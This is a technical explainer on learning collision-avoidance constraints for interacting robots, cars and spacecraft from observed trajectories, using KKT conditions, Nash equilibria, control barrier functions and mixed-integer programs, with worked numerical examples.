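# Learning collision-avoidance constraints for interacting autonomous agents from observed trajectories

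## The inference problem and the tools it uses

A collision-avoidance constraint is a condition on the motion of vehicles, robots or other moving agents that keeps them from hitting one another. The simplest is a minimum distance. Others forbid entry to a zone around an object or limit how fast two vehicles may approach each other, and some depend on velocity, so that a robot keeps further from a machine coming towards it than from one moving away. Constraint learning is the attempt to infer such a condition from recordings of agents that obey it. Engineers want to do this because a new agent on the same road or in the same warehouse must obey the constraint too, usually while doing a different task from any in the recordings.

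A constraint is a condition that a motion must satisfy, while a cost is a quantity that an agent tries to minimize, such as travel time or control effort. Some earlier methods added the rule to the cost as a penalty for coming close. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) objected in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* that an observer then cannot tell whether a motion avoided the penalty or lowered the agent's ordinary cost, so the result transfers badly to a task with a different cost. An agent will also accept the penalty and come close if doing so saves enough time.

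Observers often do not know the constraint even when every driver respects it. Drivers cannot state theirs as a formula, and the right formula would be long. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a highway merge, where a short gap is acceptable in slow, dense traffic and good weather, but fast, sparse traffic or bad weather requires a longer one.

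The constraint is also coupled, meaning that it limits the states of two or more agents at once. A wall always blocks the same places, but the patch of road that another car blocks moves, and its driver is also trying to avoid a collision, so what each driver may do depends on what the other does. *Safety with Agency* (2025), a work on driver assistance in motor racing, lists coupled motion among the difficulties of keeping robots safe around people, along with limited communication and objectives that may conflict.

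### The forward problem, the inverse problem and the cheaper path

The forward problem is the one the agent solves. Write ξ for a trajectory, meaning all positions, speeds and control actions from start to finish, and c(ξ) for its cost. The agent looks for

minimum of c(ξ), subject to the dynamics, the known constraints, and g(ξ, θ) ≤ 0.

The dynamics are the laws of motion, which prevent a car from jumping sideways, for example. The function g encodes the rule that the observer does not know, and it is zero or negative exactly when the trajectory is safe. Its parameter θ contains the numbers that determine the rule's shape. If the rule is that positions p₁ and p₂ must be at least a distance d apart, then g is d − ‖p₁ − p₂‖ at each instant, and θ is d.

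In the inverse problem, the observer has recorded trajectories, called demonstrations, and wants to infer θ. The observer normally knows the dynamics and the general form of g. Most methods also assume the cost is known, because an observer who guesses it wrong can mistake an agent's preference for a constraint.

A simple inference makes the inverse problem solvable. If an agent passed up a lower-cost path that its dynamics and the known rules allowed, some unknown constraint must have forbidden it. Chou, Berenson and Ozay turned this inference into an algorithm. Given a safe, optimal demonstration, their program samples lower-cost trajectories that obey the dynamics and join the same start and goal. Each of these must break the unknown constraint somewhere. The program then looks for a set of forbidden cells that no demonstration enters and every lower-cost trajectory enters at least once.

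Their smallest example shows how much the paths not taken contribute. It uses a 5-by-5 grid with a U-shaped forbidden region, so there are 2²⁵ possible maps, about 33.5 million, before any data. Four demonstrations, used only as proof that the cells they cross are safe, leave 256 maps. Adding the untaken paths that score better on the task's objective leaves 3. These 3 can't be narrowed further, whatever the task, because no better-scoring path runs through just one of the two doubtful cells.

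That leftover ambiguity is an instance of a general limitation, since an unsafe trajectory shows only that some point on it is forbidden, not which one. Chou and colleagues reduced the problem by varying a short stretch of a demonstration and holding the rest fixed, so that the forbidden point must be among the few that moved. Even so, they proved that when consecutive states are at most Δx apart, an observer can establish as unsafe only states within Δx of the forbidden region's edge. What can be inferred also depends on the agents' objective. If they minimise path length, a straight stretch of path is uninformative because no shorter one exists.

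The 2018 method needs demonstrations that are close to optimal, but people do not drive optimally. For human steering in a driving simulator, the researchers treated any trajectory below 90 percent of the driver's cost as certainly unsafe, and lowered that probability to zero as the cost rose to the driver's own. This was their least accurate experiment. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2019), from the same group, replaced the grid with a shape described by a few parameters. Finding the edge of such a shape can also determine its interior. For example, if the region is known to be a circle, finding enough of its edge determines the whole region. The method still had to generate lower-cost trajectories, which is difficult for systems with complicated dynamics.

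### The KKT conditions and a following car

Testing the demonstration itself removes the need for sampling. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions are equations and inequalities that the solution of a constrained optimisation problem satisfies, under mild regularity assumptions. A car stopping behind another car illustrates all four conditions.

A lead car stands 8 metres along a road. The driver behind it wants to be at 10 metres and picks a position x to minimise (x − 10)², but must stay at least d metres behind the lead car. This means x ≤ 8 − d, or equivalently g = x + d − 8 ≤ 0. An observer who does not know d sees the follower stop at 5 metres. In a second recording, the driver wants to be at 4 metres and minimises (x − 4)², and the car stops there.

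| Condition | General form | Goal 10, stops at 5 | Goal 4, stops at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | g ≤ 0 | d ≤ 3 | d ≤ 4 |
| Non-negative multiplier | λ ≥ 0 | 10 ≥ 0 | 0 ≥ 0 |
| Complementary slackness | λ · g = 0 | 10 · (d − 3) = 0, so d = 3 | true for every d |
| Stationarity | slope of cost + λ · slope of g = 0 | −10 + λ = 0, so λ = 10 | 0 + λ = 0, so λ = 0 |

Feasibility means that the car obeys the rule. The multiplier λ measures how hard the constraint pushes on the solution, and stationarity requires this push to balance the slope of the cost. At 5 the cost still falls by 10 per metre as the car moves forward, so λ is 10. Under complementary slackness, λ can be nonzero only when the constraint is active, meaning that the car has no slack left. The slack is therefore zero, and d is 3.

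The multiplier measures how quickly the cost falls as the rule is relaxed. If the rule let the driver stop a tenth of a metre further on, the cost would drop from 25 to 24.01, or about 10 per metre.

With the goal at 4, the driver stops there and the constraint does not affect where the driver stops. The observer learns only that the rule permits a gap of 4, so any d from 0 to 4 fits. These values make up the consistent parameter set, the values under which the demonstration could have arisen. A thousand recordings of drivers who all wanted to stop at 4 would not shrink this set, but a recording in which the rule kept a driver from reaching their goal would help.

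*Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) bases constraint learning on these conditions. Its program searches for a θ and multipliers that satisfy all four conditions for every demonstration. A demonstration now has to be only locally optimal, meaning that no small change to it lowers the cost, so a person who goes round an obstacle on the longer side can still supply useful data.

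Local optimality is weaker evidence than global optimality, though. In one of Chou and colleagues' two-dimensional examples, the true obstacle is a box. If the observer can assume that the demonstrations are globally optimal, part of the box is certainly unsafe. If they are only locally optimal, a flat line with no thickness, touching each path at its midpoint, explains them equally well, so no area is certainly unsafe. Chou and colleagues proved that local optimality can never reveal more than global optimality would if the observer had every trajectory that scores better on the objective than the demonstrations. No observer has all of these trajectories, and in the tests with complicated dynamics, the KKT method learned more than sampling did.

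Real demonstrations do not satisfy the stationarity equation exactly, so the usual approach is to look for the θ and multipliers that minimize the stationarity error, which measures how far a demonstration is from a perfect balance between cost and constraints. In one test, the 2020 method used five imperfect human demonstrations, recorded in virtual reality, of a seven-jointed robot bartender delivering a drink. It fitted 15 parameters in 17.2 seconds, including the edges of the bar and the space to leave around a customer.

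The remedy weakens the safety guarantee. With exact demonstrations, the true θ lies in the consistent parameter set, so a state that is safe under every value in the set is safe under the true one too. This argument fails for imperfect demonstrations, because how far a motion is from optimal has no general relation to how badly it violates the KKT conditions. In the car example, suppose the required gap is 3 metres and an inattentive driver stops at position 4.8. The equations hold exactly with λ = 10.4 and d = 3.2, so the observer infers the wrong gap with zero stationarity error. Longer trajectories usually supply more equations than unknowns, so carelessness is more likely to show up as error.

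Papadimitriou and Li (2023), in *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization*, showed how many contacts with a constraint an observer needs when the constraint has straight edges. If a system has n state variables and the constraint's offset is known, n linearly independent states on the edge determine its direction exactly. This requires the observer to know how many constraints there are and when each one is active. Without that knowledge, Papadimitriou and Li too minimise the error in the KKT conditions.

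The approach is still in use. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) starts from the same four conditions, and *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) learns collision-avoidance constraints for a quadcopter and a swimming robot.

### Several agents: local Nash equilibrium

The leader in the car example was scenery. Once it can react, "optimal" needs a new definition, because each driver's best position depends on the other's. Game theory supplies one. Zhang, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Constraint Learning in Multi-Agent Dynamic Games from Demonstrations of Local Nash Interactions*, describe the agents as players in a dynamic game, where agent i has its own cost Jᵢ, its own dynamics and constraints that may involve everybody's trajectory. Write ξᵢ for agent i's part of the joint trajectory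 and ξ₋ᵢ for everyone else's. The joint trajectory is a local Nash equilibrium if, for every agent i,

Jᵢ(ξᵢ, ξ₋ᵢ) ≤ Jᵢ(ξᵢ′, ξ₋ᵢ) for every permitted ξᵢ′ close to ξᵢ.

Under this definition, no agent can do better by slightly changing its own motion while the others' motions stay fixed. A large change might still help an agent, and another arrangement might be better for all of them.

The KKT conditions also apply with multiple agents. The observer writes them once for each agent, differentiating that agent's cost only with respect to its own trajectory, and looks for one θ that satisfies all of them.

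Now suppose the leader's driver also chooses a position, y, and prefers 8, with cost (y − 8)². The follower still wants 10, and both must keep 3 metres between them. The old outcome, with the follower at 5 and the leader at 8, is an equilibrium. So is (6, 9), because the follower cannot move past 6 while the leader is at 9, and the leader cannot drop back below 9 while the follower is at 6. Every pair from (5, 8) to (10, 13) with a gap of 3 is an equilibrium for the same reason. An observer cannot predict which one will occur, but can infer d = 3 from any of them, because they all have the same gap and at least one positive multiplier. The equilibria differ in how much each driver gives way, from only the follower at (5, 8) to only the leader at (10, 13).

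Some formulations narrow the choice of equilibrium. *Inverse Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* (2026) treats games with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and random disturbances, in which all agents share both the collision-avoidance constraint and its multiplier. In the two-car example, a shared multiplier leaves one equilibrium, with the cars at 7.5 and 10.5 and λ = 5 for both drivers.

It is a strong assumption that recorded trajectories form an equilibrium, because it means the agents' plans were already consistent with each other. Two strangers who both brake, then both go, then both brake again are avoiding a collision, but their motion need not be an equilibrium of any game.

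### Control barrier functions and safety filters

The KKT approach treats a whole trajectory as a plan. Many robots, and arguably many drivers, instead head for their goal and correct their motion when they get too close to another agent. Control barrier functions describe this reactive behaviour.

Take a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. In the 1940s the mathematician Nagumo showed when a system stays in such a set: at the edge, h must not be decreasing. A controller that acts only at the edge would brake at the last instant, so the modern definition, which Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, survey, extends the condition inwards. The function h is a control barrier function (CBF) if in every state there is an available action u with

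ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes under that action, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The inequality limits how fast h can fall, and the limit tightens to zero as the system approaches the edge of the safe set. Ames and colleagues state that, under mild smoothness conditions, any controller that always satisfies the inequality keeps a system that starts in the safe set from leaving it. If noise pushes the system out, satisfying the same inequality brings it back.

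A safety filter is a rule that monitors an intended action and changes it only as far as safety requires. Engineers also build such filters by other means, among them worst-case reachability analysis and predictive control. The version based on a CBF takes the nominal action u₀, the one the agent would choose if left alone, and replaces it with the action u that solves

minimum of ‖u − u₀‖², subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

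If the nominal action already satisfies the inequality, the agent takes it unchanged. Otherwise, the agent takes the nearest action that does. The formula remains standard. For example, *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) uses it with α(h) equal to a constant times h.

In the earlier example, the leader is parked at position 8 and d = 3. If the follower's driver controls speed v directly and α(h) = 0.5h, then h = 5 − x, ḣ = −v, and the filter imposes v ≤ 0.5 · (5 − x). At position 1, the limit is 2 metres per second, so the filter leaves an intended speed of 1.5 unchanged. At position 4, the limit is 0.5, so the filter reduces an intended speed of 3 to 0.5.

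An observer who knows α can work backwards from the filtered speed to d. If they see an intended speed of 3 reduced to 0.5 at position 4, they can solve 0.5 = 0.5 · (4 − d) to find d = 3. From the driver who went at 1.5 as intended, they learn only that d ≤ 4. This is the same pattern as in the KKT table, because the filter is also a small optimisation problem with a multiplier. *Inverse Safety Filtering* (2026) applies this inference to teams of robots that learn missing information about their surroundings from one another.

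The example makes the method look easier to apply than it is, because drivers control acceleration, which does not immediately affect the rate of change of a function of position alone. Remy, Fridovich-Keil and Leung (2024), in *Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions*, point to higher-order versions of the inequality for such cases. They also note that finding a valid CBF is often hard. One can pick a plausible function and allow small violations, which is acceptable for analysing behaviour but not for controlling a vehicle.

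### Simulations, laboratory robots and traffic

Researchers test these ideas on different kinds of data, the cleanest of which is simulated equilibria. Zhang and colleagues choose a constraint and costs, solve the forward game for trajectories, and then test whether their algorithm can recover the constraint from them. Success is easy to check because the true constraint is known. But the data satisfy the method's assumptions by construction, and the researchers ensure that the constraint is active. Such a test can show that the mathematics and the software work, but it provides no evidence that any real agent plays a local Nash equilibrium.

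Laboratory robots add friction, delay and imperfect tracking. When Zhang and colleagues moved to two wheeled robots, the recordings were no longer guaranteed to satisfy the KKT conditions exactly, so the team minimised the stationarity error instead. The experimenters still know the true constraint, which makes these runs the most informative compromise available. The runs are not independent tests, though, because the same people chose the task, the costs and the constraint.

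Traffic recordings have the independence, but they don't contain the true constraint, so nobody can compare an estimate with it. Drivers also differ, their cost functions are unknown, and most of them are far from any constraint most of the time. Remy and colleagues have to make an assumption about each agent's desired action, for instance that the agent would have followed a nominal trajectory if the others had not been there. An error in that assumption carries over into the estimate. For example, if the driver at position 4 had meant to go at 0.5 metres per second all along, the filter never intervened, and the observer who reported d = 3 had evidence only that d ≤ 3.

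## Two simulated spacecraft: fitting a keep-out zone to noisy trajectories

Engineers who plan the motion of spacecraft near one another already write their safety rules as constraints. *Mission-Centric Requirements Analysis of Model Predictive Control in Spacecraft Rendezvous* (2026) lists thrust limits, line-of-sight cones and keep-out zones, which are regions around an object that other craft may not enter. The numbers in such a constraint are harder to choose than its form. *Learning Hyperplanes for Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance in Space* (Palafox, Yu and Fridovich-Keil, 2023) proposed learning them from recorded trajectories. It was an early attempt to fit inequality constraints between several robots, when methods for inverse games mostly fitted cost functions. Later methods have superseded it because they also describe which other values would fit, but its results on noise and reuse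 are still instructive.

### A line that turns around the zone

Suppose spacecraft A must stay at least ρ metres from spacecraft B. The positions outside a circle do not form a convex set, meaning that a straight line between two safe positions can cut through the forbidden region. This makes planning harder, because the program has to choose a side on which to pass. The usual way round the difficulty is the rotating-hyperplane method, which *Advances in Trajectory Optimization for Space Vehicle Control* (2021) traces to papers by Park and colleagues in 2011 and Di Cairano and colleagues in 2012. It replaces the circle with a straight line that touches it, and A must stay on the side of the line away from B. A fixed line would stop A from ever reaching the far side of B, so the line turns around the circle at a steady rate ω. (In three dimensions the line becomes a plane.)

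Palafox and colleagues centre the circle on a craft that is itself moving and planning. At each time step t the constraint is

H_t = n_t · (p_A − p_B) − ρ ≥ 0, with n_t = (cos(α + ωτ), sin(α + ωτ)).

Here p_A and p_B are the positions at that step, τ is the number of seconds since the start, and α is the direction from B to A at the start. The arrow n_t has length 1 and points away from B, at right angles to the line. (The published formula has A's position where B's belongs, evidently a misprint, since H would then equal −ρ at every step.)

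The product n_t · (p_A − p_B) is A's distance from B measured along the arrow, which can't exceed the true distance. A trajectory that satisfies the constraint therefore keeps the craft at least ρ apart. The converse is not true, because A can be 100 metres from B and still be on the wrong side of the line.

In the test scenario, the extra strictness makes B cross in front of A. A starts 100 metres above the origin of a map and has to reach a point 100 metres below it. B starts 100 metres to the left of the origin and has to reach a point 100 metres to the right. Both start at rest and have 220 seconds, so without collision avoidance they would meet near the middle. At the start, the arrow points up and to the right, from B to A. With ω at 0.015 radians per second, it has turned by about 95 degrees after 110 seconds and points up and to the left. A must now be at least 30 metres from B in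 that direction, so B has to have crossed in front while A is still on its way down. If ω were negative, the arrow would turn the other way and A would cross first.

Unlike a minimum distance, the turning line determines which spacecraft crosses first, so ω affects the timing of the manoeuvre as well as its safety.

Engineers have usually set this rate by hand. *Variable-Horizon Guidance for Autonomous Rendezvous and Docking to a Tumbling Target* (2021) describes it as a parameter to tune heuristically and proposes a heuristic. A bad choice of the rate or ρ can leave the problem with no solution. If the line turns too fast, the craft lack the thrust to keep up, and if ρ is larger than their initial separation, they may break the rule at the start. Palafox and colleagues say that trial and error works for two robots but not for more, because the geometry becomes too complicated.

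### Matching the recorded trajectory

The researchers model the encounter as a game. Each craft minimises its squared distance from its goal at the final moment, plus a small charge for thrust. It must obey the equations of orbital motion, a thrust limit and the turning-line constraint. They assume that the recorded trajectory is an equilibrium of this game, and look for the ω and ρ whose equilibrium comes closest to it. Their program repeats four steps:

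1. Solve the game for the current values of ω and ρ.
2. Add up the squared differences between the predicted and recorded states. This sum is the loss.
3. Calculate how the predicted trajectory would shift if ω or ρ changed slightly.
4. Change ω and ρ a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

For step 1, the program collects the KKT conditions of both craft into a mixed complementarity problem. This is a list of unknowns, here the positions, velocities, thrusts and multipliers, each paired with an expression that must be zero unless the unknown is at a bound. Complementary slackness already has this form. Standard software solves for all the unknowns together. The two craft share one multiplier for the constraint between them, which is how the two-car example was reduced to a single equilibrium. Sharing the multiplier is useful here because step 2 compares a single predicted trajectory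 with the recording.

Step 3 comes from Liu, Peters and Alonso-Mora (2022), in *Learning to Play Trajectory Games Against Opponents with Unknown Objectives*, who built the solver to infer other vehicles' goals and preferred speeds, and suggested extending it to constraints. When a parameter changes slightly, an unknown that is firmly at its bound stays there. The other unknowns, z, must move so that their expressions, F, remain zero. That requirement determines how far they move:

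∂z/∂θ = −(∂F/∂z)⁻¹ · ∂F/∂θ.

The derivative doesn't exist when a constraint has no slack and a multiplier of zero. Liu and colleagues use a one-sided substitute in that case, but they never needed it in 100 simulations of a two-robot chase.

Matching the recording to a computed trajectory requires solving a game at every step. Substituting the recording directly into the KKT conditions would avoid this, but it requires the thrusts as well as the positions. Noise can also put a recorded position inside the keep-out zone, where no multipliers satisfy the conditions. Matching works without the thrusts and can handle such positions, because it compares the recording with a trajectory computed to obey the constraint.

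Liu and colleagues' planner solves the game repeatedly, and in simulated motorway merging its average computation time rose from 0.08 seconds with three vehicles to 0.68 with seven. Only the three-vehicle version ran in real time. Including the inequality constraints made merging safer. With seven vehicles, the planner had one collision in 100 trials, compared with seven for a planner that ignored those constraints when inferring what the other drivers wanted.

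### When the gradient is zero

Gradient descent can learn about a constraint only if the constraint affects the predicted trajectory. Suppose the lead car is again parked at 8 metres and the required gap d is 3 metres. The follower's target stopping point is now 6 metres, but the rule means it must stop at 5. The observer records 5 and tries two starting guesses for d.

| Guess for d | Furthest permitted position | Predicted stop | Loss | Slope of the loss |
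|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0.25 | −1 |
| 1 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

Starting from d = 2.5, the program follows the slope and correctly increases d towards 3. At d = 1, the follower in the model stops where it would have stopped without the rule. Raising d to 1.1 would change nothing, so the slope is zero and the program stays at 1, even though its prediction is off by a metre. It gets stuck because the rule is inactive in the prediction, although it was active in the recording.

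Palafox and colleagues argue that the turning line largely avoids this problem. The same ω and ρ appear in the constraint at every time step after the first, which gives about 44 constraints over 220 seconds in 5-second steps. Most are inactive, but at least one must be active if the line is what prevents a collision. One active constraint is enough to make the predicted trajectory respond to ω and ρ, which gives the program a direction in which to improve them. They report that every line in their randomised trials had at least one active step.

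The layout of the test helps because the craft would meet in the middle if nothing kept them apart, so any positive radius has an effect. If their routes were well separated, a small initial guess for ρ could leave the program as stuck as the observer who started from 1. A nonzero gradient means only that the current pair of values can be improved, not that just one pair fits the recording.

### What noise did to the two numbers

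For the main experiment, the researchers set ω to 0.015 radians per second and ρ to 30 metres, solved the game and treated the solution as the expert's trajectory. They made 400 copies with Gaussian noise added, 20 at each of 20 noise levels. (The text gives standard deviations from 0 to 20, while the table of settings lists 0 to 40 metres in steps of 5.) The program started each time with ω at 0.008 radians per second and ρ at 10 metres, and took 30 gradient steps.

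The method's estimate of the rotation rate ω stayed very close to the true value even under extreme noise, but its estimate of the radius ρ became less accurate as the noise grew. Palafox and colleagues think this is probably because the solution is less sensitive to ρ than to ω. A different ω requires a larger change in the trajectory than a different ρ does, and the thrust limit may rule out large changes.

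The numbers in the scenario support this. At the true rate, the line makes a quarter turn in 105 seconds, about when the craft cross. At the initial guess of 0.008, it takes 196 seconds, nearly the whole run, so the craft would have to pass around each other much later. An error that large is visible along the whole path. But a radius of 27 metres instead of 30 moves the line by only 3 metres, which is hard to detect in noise of 10 or 20 metres. The craft also have little spare thrust. Each weighs 100 kilograms and can push with 1 newton in each direction. Ignoring orbital effects, full thrust for the whole run would carry a craft about 242 metres, and its goal is 200 metres away.

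The team also solved the game again with the learned values and measured how far the result was from the noise-free original. For noise below 5, the error was fairly small relative to the 200-metre journeys. This is good evidence that the method can reproduce a trajectory, but weaker evidence that it has found the safety margin, because two different radii can produce nearly the same path. If the learned radius is smaller than the expert's, a planner that uses it will let the craft come closer than the expert's rule allowed.

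All of the "expert" data were simulated, and no person flew any of the trajectories. The paper proposes recording human operators, and names tracked manoeuvres in orbit as future work. The noise imitates sensor error in observations of two craft that play the equilibrium perfectly. A human pilot who brakes early, or who allows 40 metres because 30 feels too close, makes errors that don't average out around an equilibrium. The program was also given the correct form of the constraint. Real operators may not follow a line that turns at a constant rate, and in three dimensions they might pass above one another, which this constraint forbids because it ignores height. Palafox and colleagues accept this restriction to keep the formula simple, and say the constraint suffices for common manoeuvres such as docking.

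### Six robots, and craft that start out moving

The researchers reused the two-spacecraft parameters in a game with six spacecraft, changing the starting points and goals and adding constraints for the new pairs. The solver found a collision-free trajectory. The shared turning direction may partly explain this. If every pair must circle each other in the same direction, the group moves like traffic on a roundabout, and two pairs are less likely to require conflicting motions from the same spacecraft.

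Reusing the learned parameters worked less well when the craft were already moving at the start. In the expert trajectory, they began at rest. The team added random initial velocities, ran 20 trials at each level and counted how often the solver converged on a collision-free trajectory. A failed trial therefore means that the solver did not find a plan, not that the craft crashed. The team found that the learned parameters were sensitive to these velocity changes, and more so with more robots, which they attributed to crowding. Changes in starting position seemed to matter little, though the team calls this finding anecdotal.

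The timetable built into the constraint probably contributes. The line turns at a fixed rate whatever the craft are doing, and a craft that starts at 1 metre per second in the wrong direction would drift 220 metres during the run without thrust. Full thrust can change its speed by only 2.2 metres per second in that time. A minimum distance would transfer more easily, because it doesn't depend on when the craft arrive. Palafox and colleagues suggest that the sensitivity may not matter if conditions in practice resemble those in the demonstrations, but an engineer applying a learned rule to a new task can't assume they will.

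### One answer, whatever the data

The program returns one value of ω and one of ρ. Minimising squared differences amounts to choosing the parameters that make the recording most probable under Gaussian noise, and *Auto-Encoding Bayesian Inverse Games* (2024) points out that such estimates carry no measure of uncertainty and can be poor when the observations are uninformative. The spread of results across the 20 noisy copies gives some idea of the uncertainty, but the experimenters needed the original to make those copies, and someone with a single recording gets only the two values. If the line never affects the predicted motion, the program returns the initial guesses, 0.008 and 10, and nothing in the output distinguishes them from values the data support.

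*Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives* (2025) still solves a game and follows its gradient, in this case to infer what each agent believes the others want. To add the missing uncertainty, *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (Jain, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network around a game solver of this type to produce a range of plausible parameters with their probabilities. In its example, a car has just entered a junction. A method that gives only a single best estimate may confidently predict that the car will go straight on, when an experienced driver would allow for a left turn. Zhang and colleagues instead work from the KKT conditions, which for exact equilibria yield a set of trajectories guaranteed to be safe even when the data leave the constraint uncertain.

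## Robots at a Nash equilibrium: recovering their constraint from optimality conditions

The program for the two spacecraft computes a new equilibrium every time it tries new values for the constraint. Zhang and colleagues avoid this in a method they published in 2025 and revised in March 2026. They assume that the recording is already an equilibrium and substitute its positions and control actions into every agent's KKT conditions, which leaves only the constraint's parameters and the multipliers unknown. A solver then looks for values that satisfy all the conditions at once. Most of their method comes from the single-agent method that Chou and colleagues published in 2020. Two robots that can move only along a line are enough to show what changes when there are several agents.

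### Two robots on a line

Two robots stand on a line at positions x₁ and x₂, in metres. Robot 1's cost, x₁², is lowest at 0, and robot 2's cost, (x₂ − 1)², is lowest at 1. Robot 2 is on the right, and each robot must stay at least d metres from the other, so g = d − (x₂ − x₁) ≤ 0. An observer who knows the costs but not d sees robot 1 at −0.5 and robot 2 at 1.5.

At −0.5, robot 1's cost has a slope of −1, so it would fall if the robot moved right, towards its goal. At 1.5, robot 2's cost has a slope of 1. Moving robot 1 to the right raises g and moving robot 2 to the right lowers it, so the stationarity conditions are

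robot 1: −1 + λ₁ = 0, so λ₁ = 1

robot 2: 1 − λ₂ = 0, so λ₂ = 1.

Both multipliers are positive, so d equals the gap between the robots, which is 2 metres.

Positions 0 and 2 are also an equilibrium under this rule. Robot 1 is at its goal, so its multiplier and the slope of its cost are both zero. Robot 2 is a metre beyond its goal, where its cost has a slope of 2, so λ₂ = 2. The observer again finds d = 2. As with the two cars, a range of equilibria have the same gap.

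The table compares three observers who make different assumptions about the robots. The error is the smallest possible sum of the absolute residuals in the two stationarity conditions.

| Observer's assumption | Robots at −0.5 and 1.5 | Robots at 0 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Each robot has its own multiplier | λ₁ = 1, λ₂ = 1, error 0 | λ₁ = 0, λ₂ = 2, error 0 |
| Robot 1 is a moving obstacle with no constraint | λ₂ = 1, error 1 | λ₂ = 2, error 0 |
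| Both robots share one multiplier | λ = 1, error 0 | error 2 |

An observer who treats robot 1 as an unconstrained obstacle has no multiplier to balance the slope of robot 1's cost. In this model, robot 1 stands half a metre from its goal even though nothing prevents it from getting there. The observer can still recover d = 2 from robot 2's optimality condition, but must attribute robot 1's position to a mistake. When the robots are at 0 and 2, this observer sees no inconsistency.

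*Inverse Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* uses a multiplier shared by both robots. This fits the robots that split the inconvenience evenly but fails for the pair at 0 and 2, where only robot 2 gives way. Zhang and colleagues give each agent its own multipliers, so they don't have to know in advance how the agents split the inconvenience.

The robots may also need different gaps. Suppose robot 1 needs 1 metre and robot 2 needs 2 metres. Positions −0.5 and 1.5 are then no longer an equilibrium, because robot 1 has a metre to spare and would move back to its goal. The only remaining equilibrium is 0 and 2. The robot that needs the larger gap does all the avoiding, and the observer learns that robot 2 needs exactly 2 metres but only that robot 1 needs at most 2 metres.

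### The conditions for a whole trajectory

For a recorded trajectory ξ, every agent i must satisfy

hᵢ(ξ) = 0 and gᵢ(ξ, θ) ≤ 0

λᵢ ≥ 0 and λᵢ · gᵢ(ξ, θ) = 0

∇ᵢJᵢ(ξ) + λᵢ · ∇ᵢgᵢ(ξ, θ) + νᵢ · ∇ᵢhᵢ(ξ) = 0.

The equations hᵢ = 0 contain the laws of motion and the agent's start and goal. Their multipliers νᵢ can have either sign. The symbol ∇ᵢ denotes the gradient with respect to agent i's own states and actions, with the other agents' trajectories held fixed. Constraints the observer already knows enter in the same way as gᵢ. Agent i has a separate unknown constraint, with its own multiplier, for each other agent at each time step. Each recording has its own multipliers, but θ must be the same across all recordings.

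*Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives* uses the fuller name "local generalized Nash equilibrium" for such a trajectory. "Generalized" means that the other agents' motion affects an agent's constraints as well as its objective.

These conditions are necessary but not sufficient for equilibrium, as Zhang and colleagues note in a May 2025 workshop version. The search may therefore keep some values of θ that a complete test of equilibrium would reject.

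### Writing "outside the box" as a linear program

Solvers are fast and reliable when all the conditions are linear in the unknowns. These conditions are not linear, because they multiply unknowns together and because staying outside a shape involves a choice between alternatives.

Suppose each robot must stay out of a box centred on the other, with unknown half-width w and half-height v. At some instant, one robot is 3 metres to the right of the other and 0.5 metres above it. It is outside the box if it lies beyond at least one of the four faces, meaning that 3 ≥ w, or −3 ≥ w, or 0.5 ≥ v, or −0.5 ≥ v. A linear program requires all its inequalities to hold together, so it has no way to express "or". A mixed-integer linear program does, because some of its variables can take only the values 0 and 1 and so act as switches. Each face β gets a switch z:

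distance in the direction of face β ≥ offset of face β − M · (1 − z), with at least one switch equal to 1.

M is a large constant, say 100. If the right-hand face's switch is 1, the inequality is 3 ≥ w, as intended. If the left-hand face's switch is 0, the inequality is −3 ≥ w − 100, which is true for any plausible width, so it has no effect. This is called the big-M device. The solver decides which switches to turn on. Chou and colleagues point out that M has to be large enough, or the guarantee of safety can fail.

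Complementary slackness also contains a choice, because either the multiplier or the slack must be zero. Two more switches express it:

multiplier ≤ M · s, slack ≤ M · r, and s + r ≤ 2 − q.

The switch q is 1 for each face where complementary slackness is enforced at that instant and 0 for the others, and at least one face must have q equal to 1. For those faces, s and r cannot both be 1, so the multiplier or the slack must be zero.

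Only faces that count may push on the robot, so the stationarity condition contains the product q · L, where L is the multiplier times the slope of that face's constraint. When the observer knows which way the faces point and lacks only their offsets, the slope is a known number and L is linear in the multiplier. The product with q remains. Because q is either 0 or 1, a new variable R can replace the product exactly, provided that L lies between −B and B for some known B:

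−B · q ≤ R ≤ B · q

L − B · (1 − q) ≤ R ≤ L + B · (1 − q).

The first line makes R zero when q is 0, and the second makes R equal to L when q is 1. The problem is now linear apart from the 0-or-1 switches, and Zhang and colleagues give it to Gurobi, a commercial solver that can either find a solution or prove that none exists.

A plain minimum distance is easier because there is only one inequality for each pair and time step, with no faces to choose from, and the slope does not depend on the unknown distance. A polygon whose faces point in unknown directions is harder because the multiplier then multiplies another continuous unknown, and their product has no exact linear substitute. Gurobi can still handle this bilinear form, but more slowly. The alternative is a relaxation, introduced by Chou and colleagues, that replaces the product with a free variable. This relaxation cannot recover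 the constraint's parameters, but it can still establish that particular states are safe.

### Why a trajectory in the guaranteed safe set is safe

The guaranteed safe set contains the trajectories that are safe under every value in the consistent parameter set. Zhang and colleagues prove that it lies inside the true safe set.

The proof extends the argument for a single agent. The recordings are equilibria under the true parameter θ*, so θ* satisfies every agent's optimality conditions for some multipliers and belongs to the consistent set. A trajectory that is safe under every value in the set is therefore safe under θ*, and the same reasoning applies to trajectories that are unsafe under every value.

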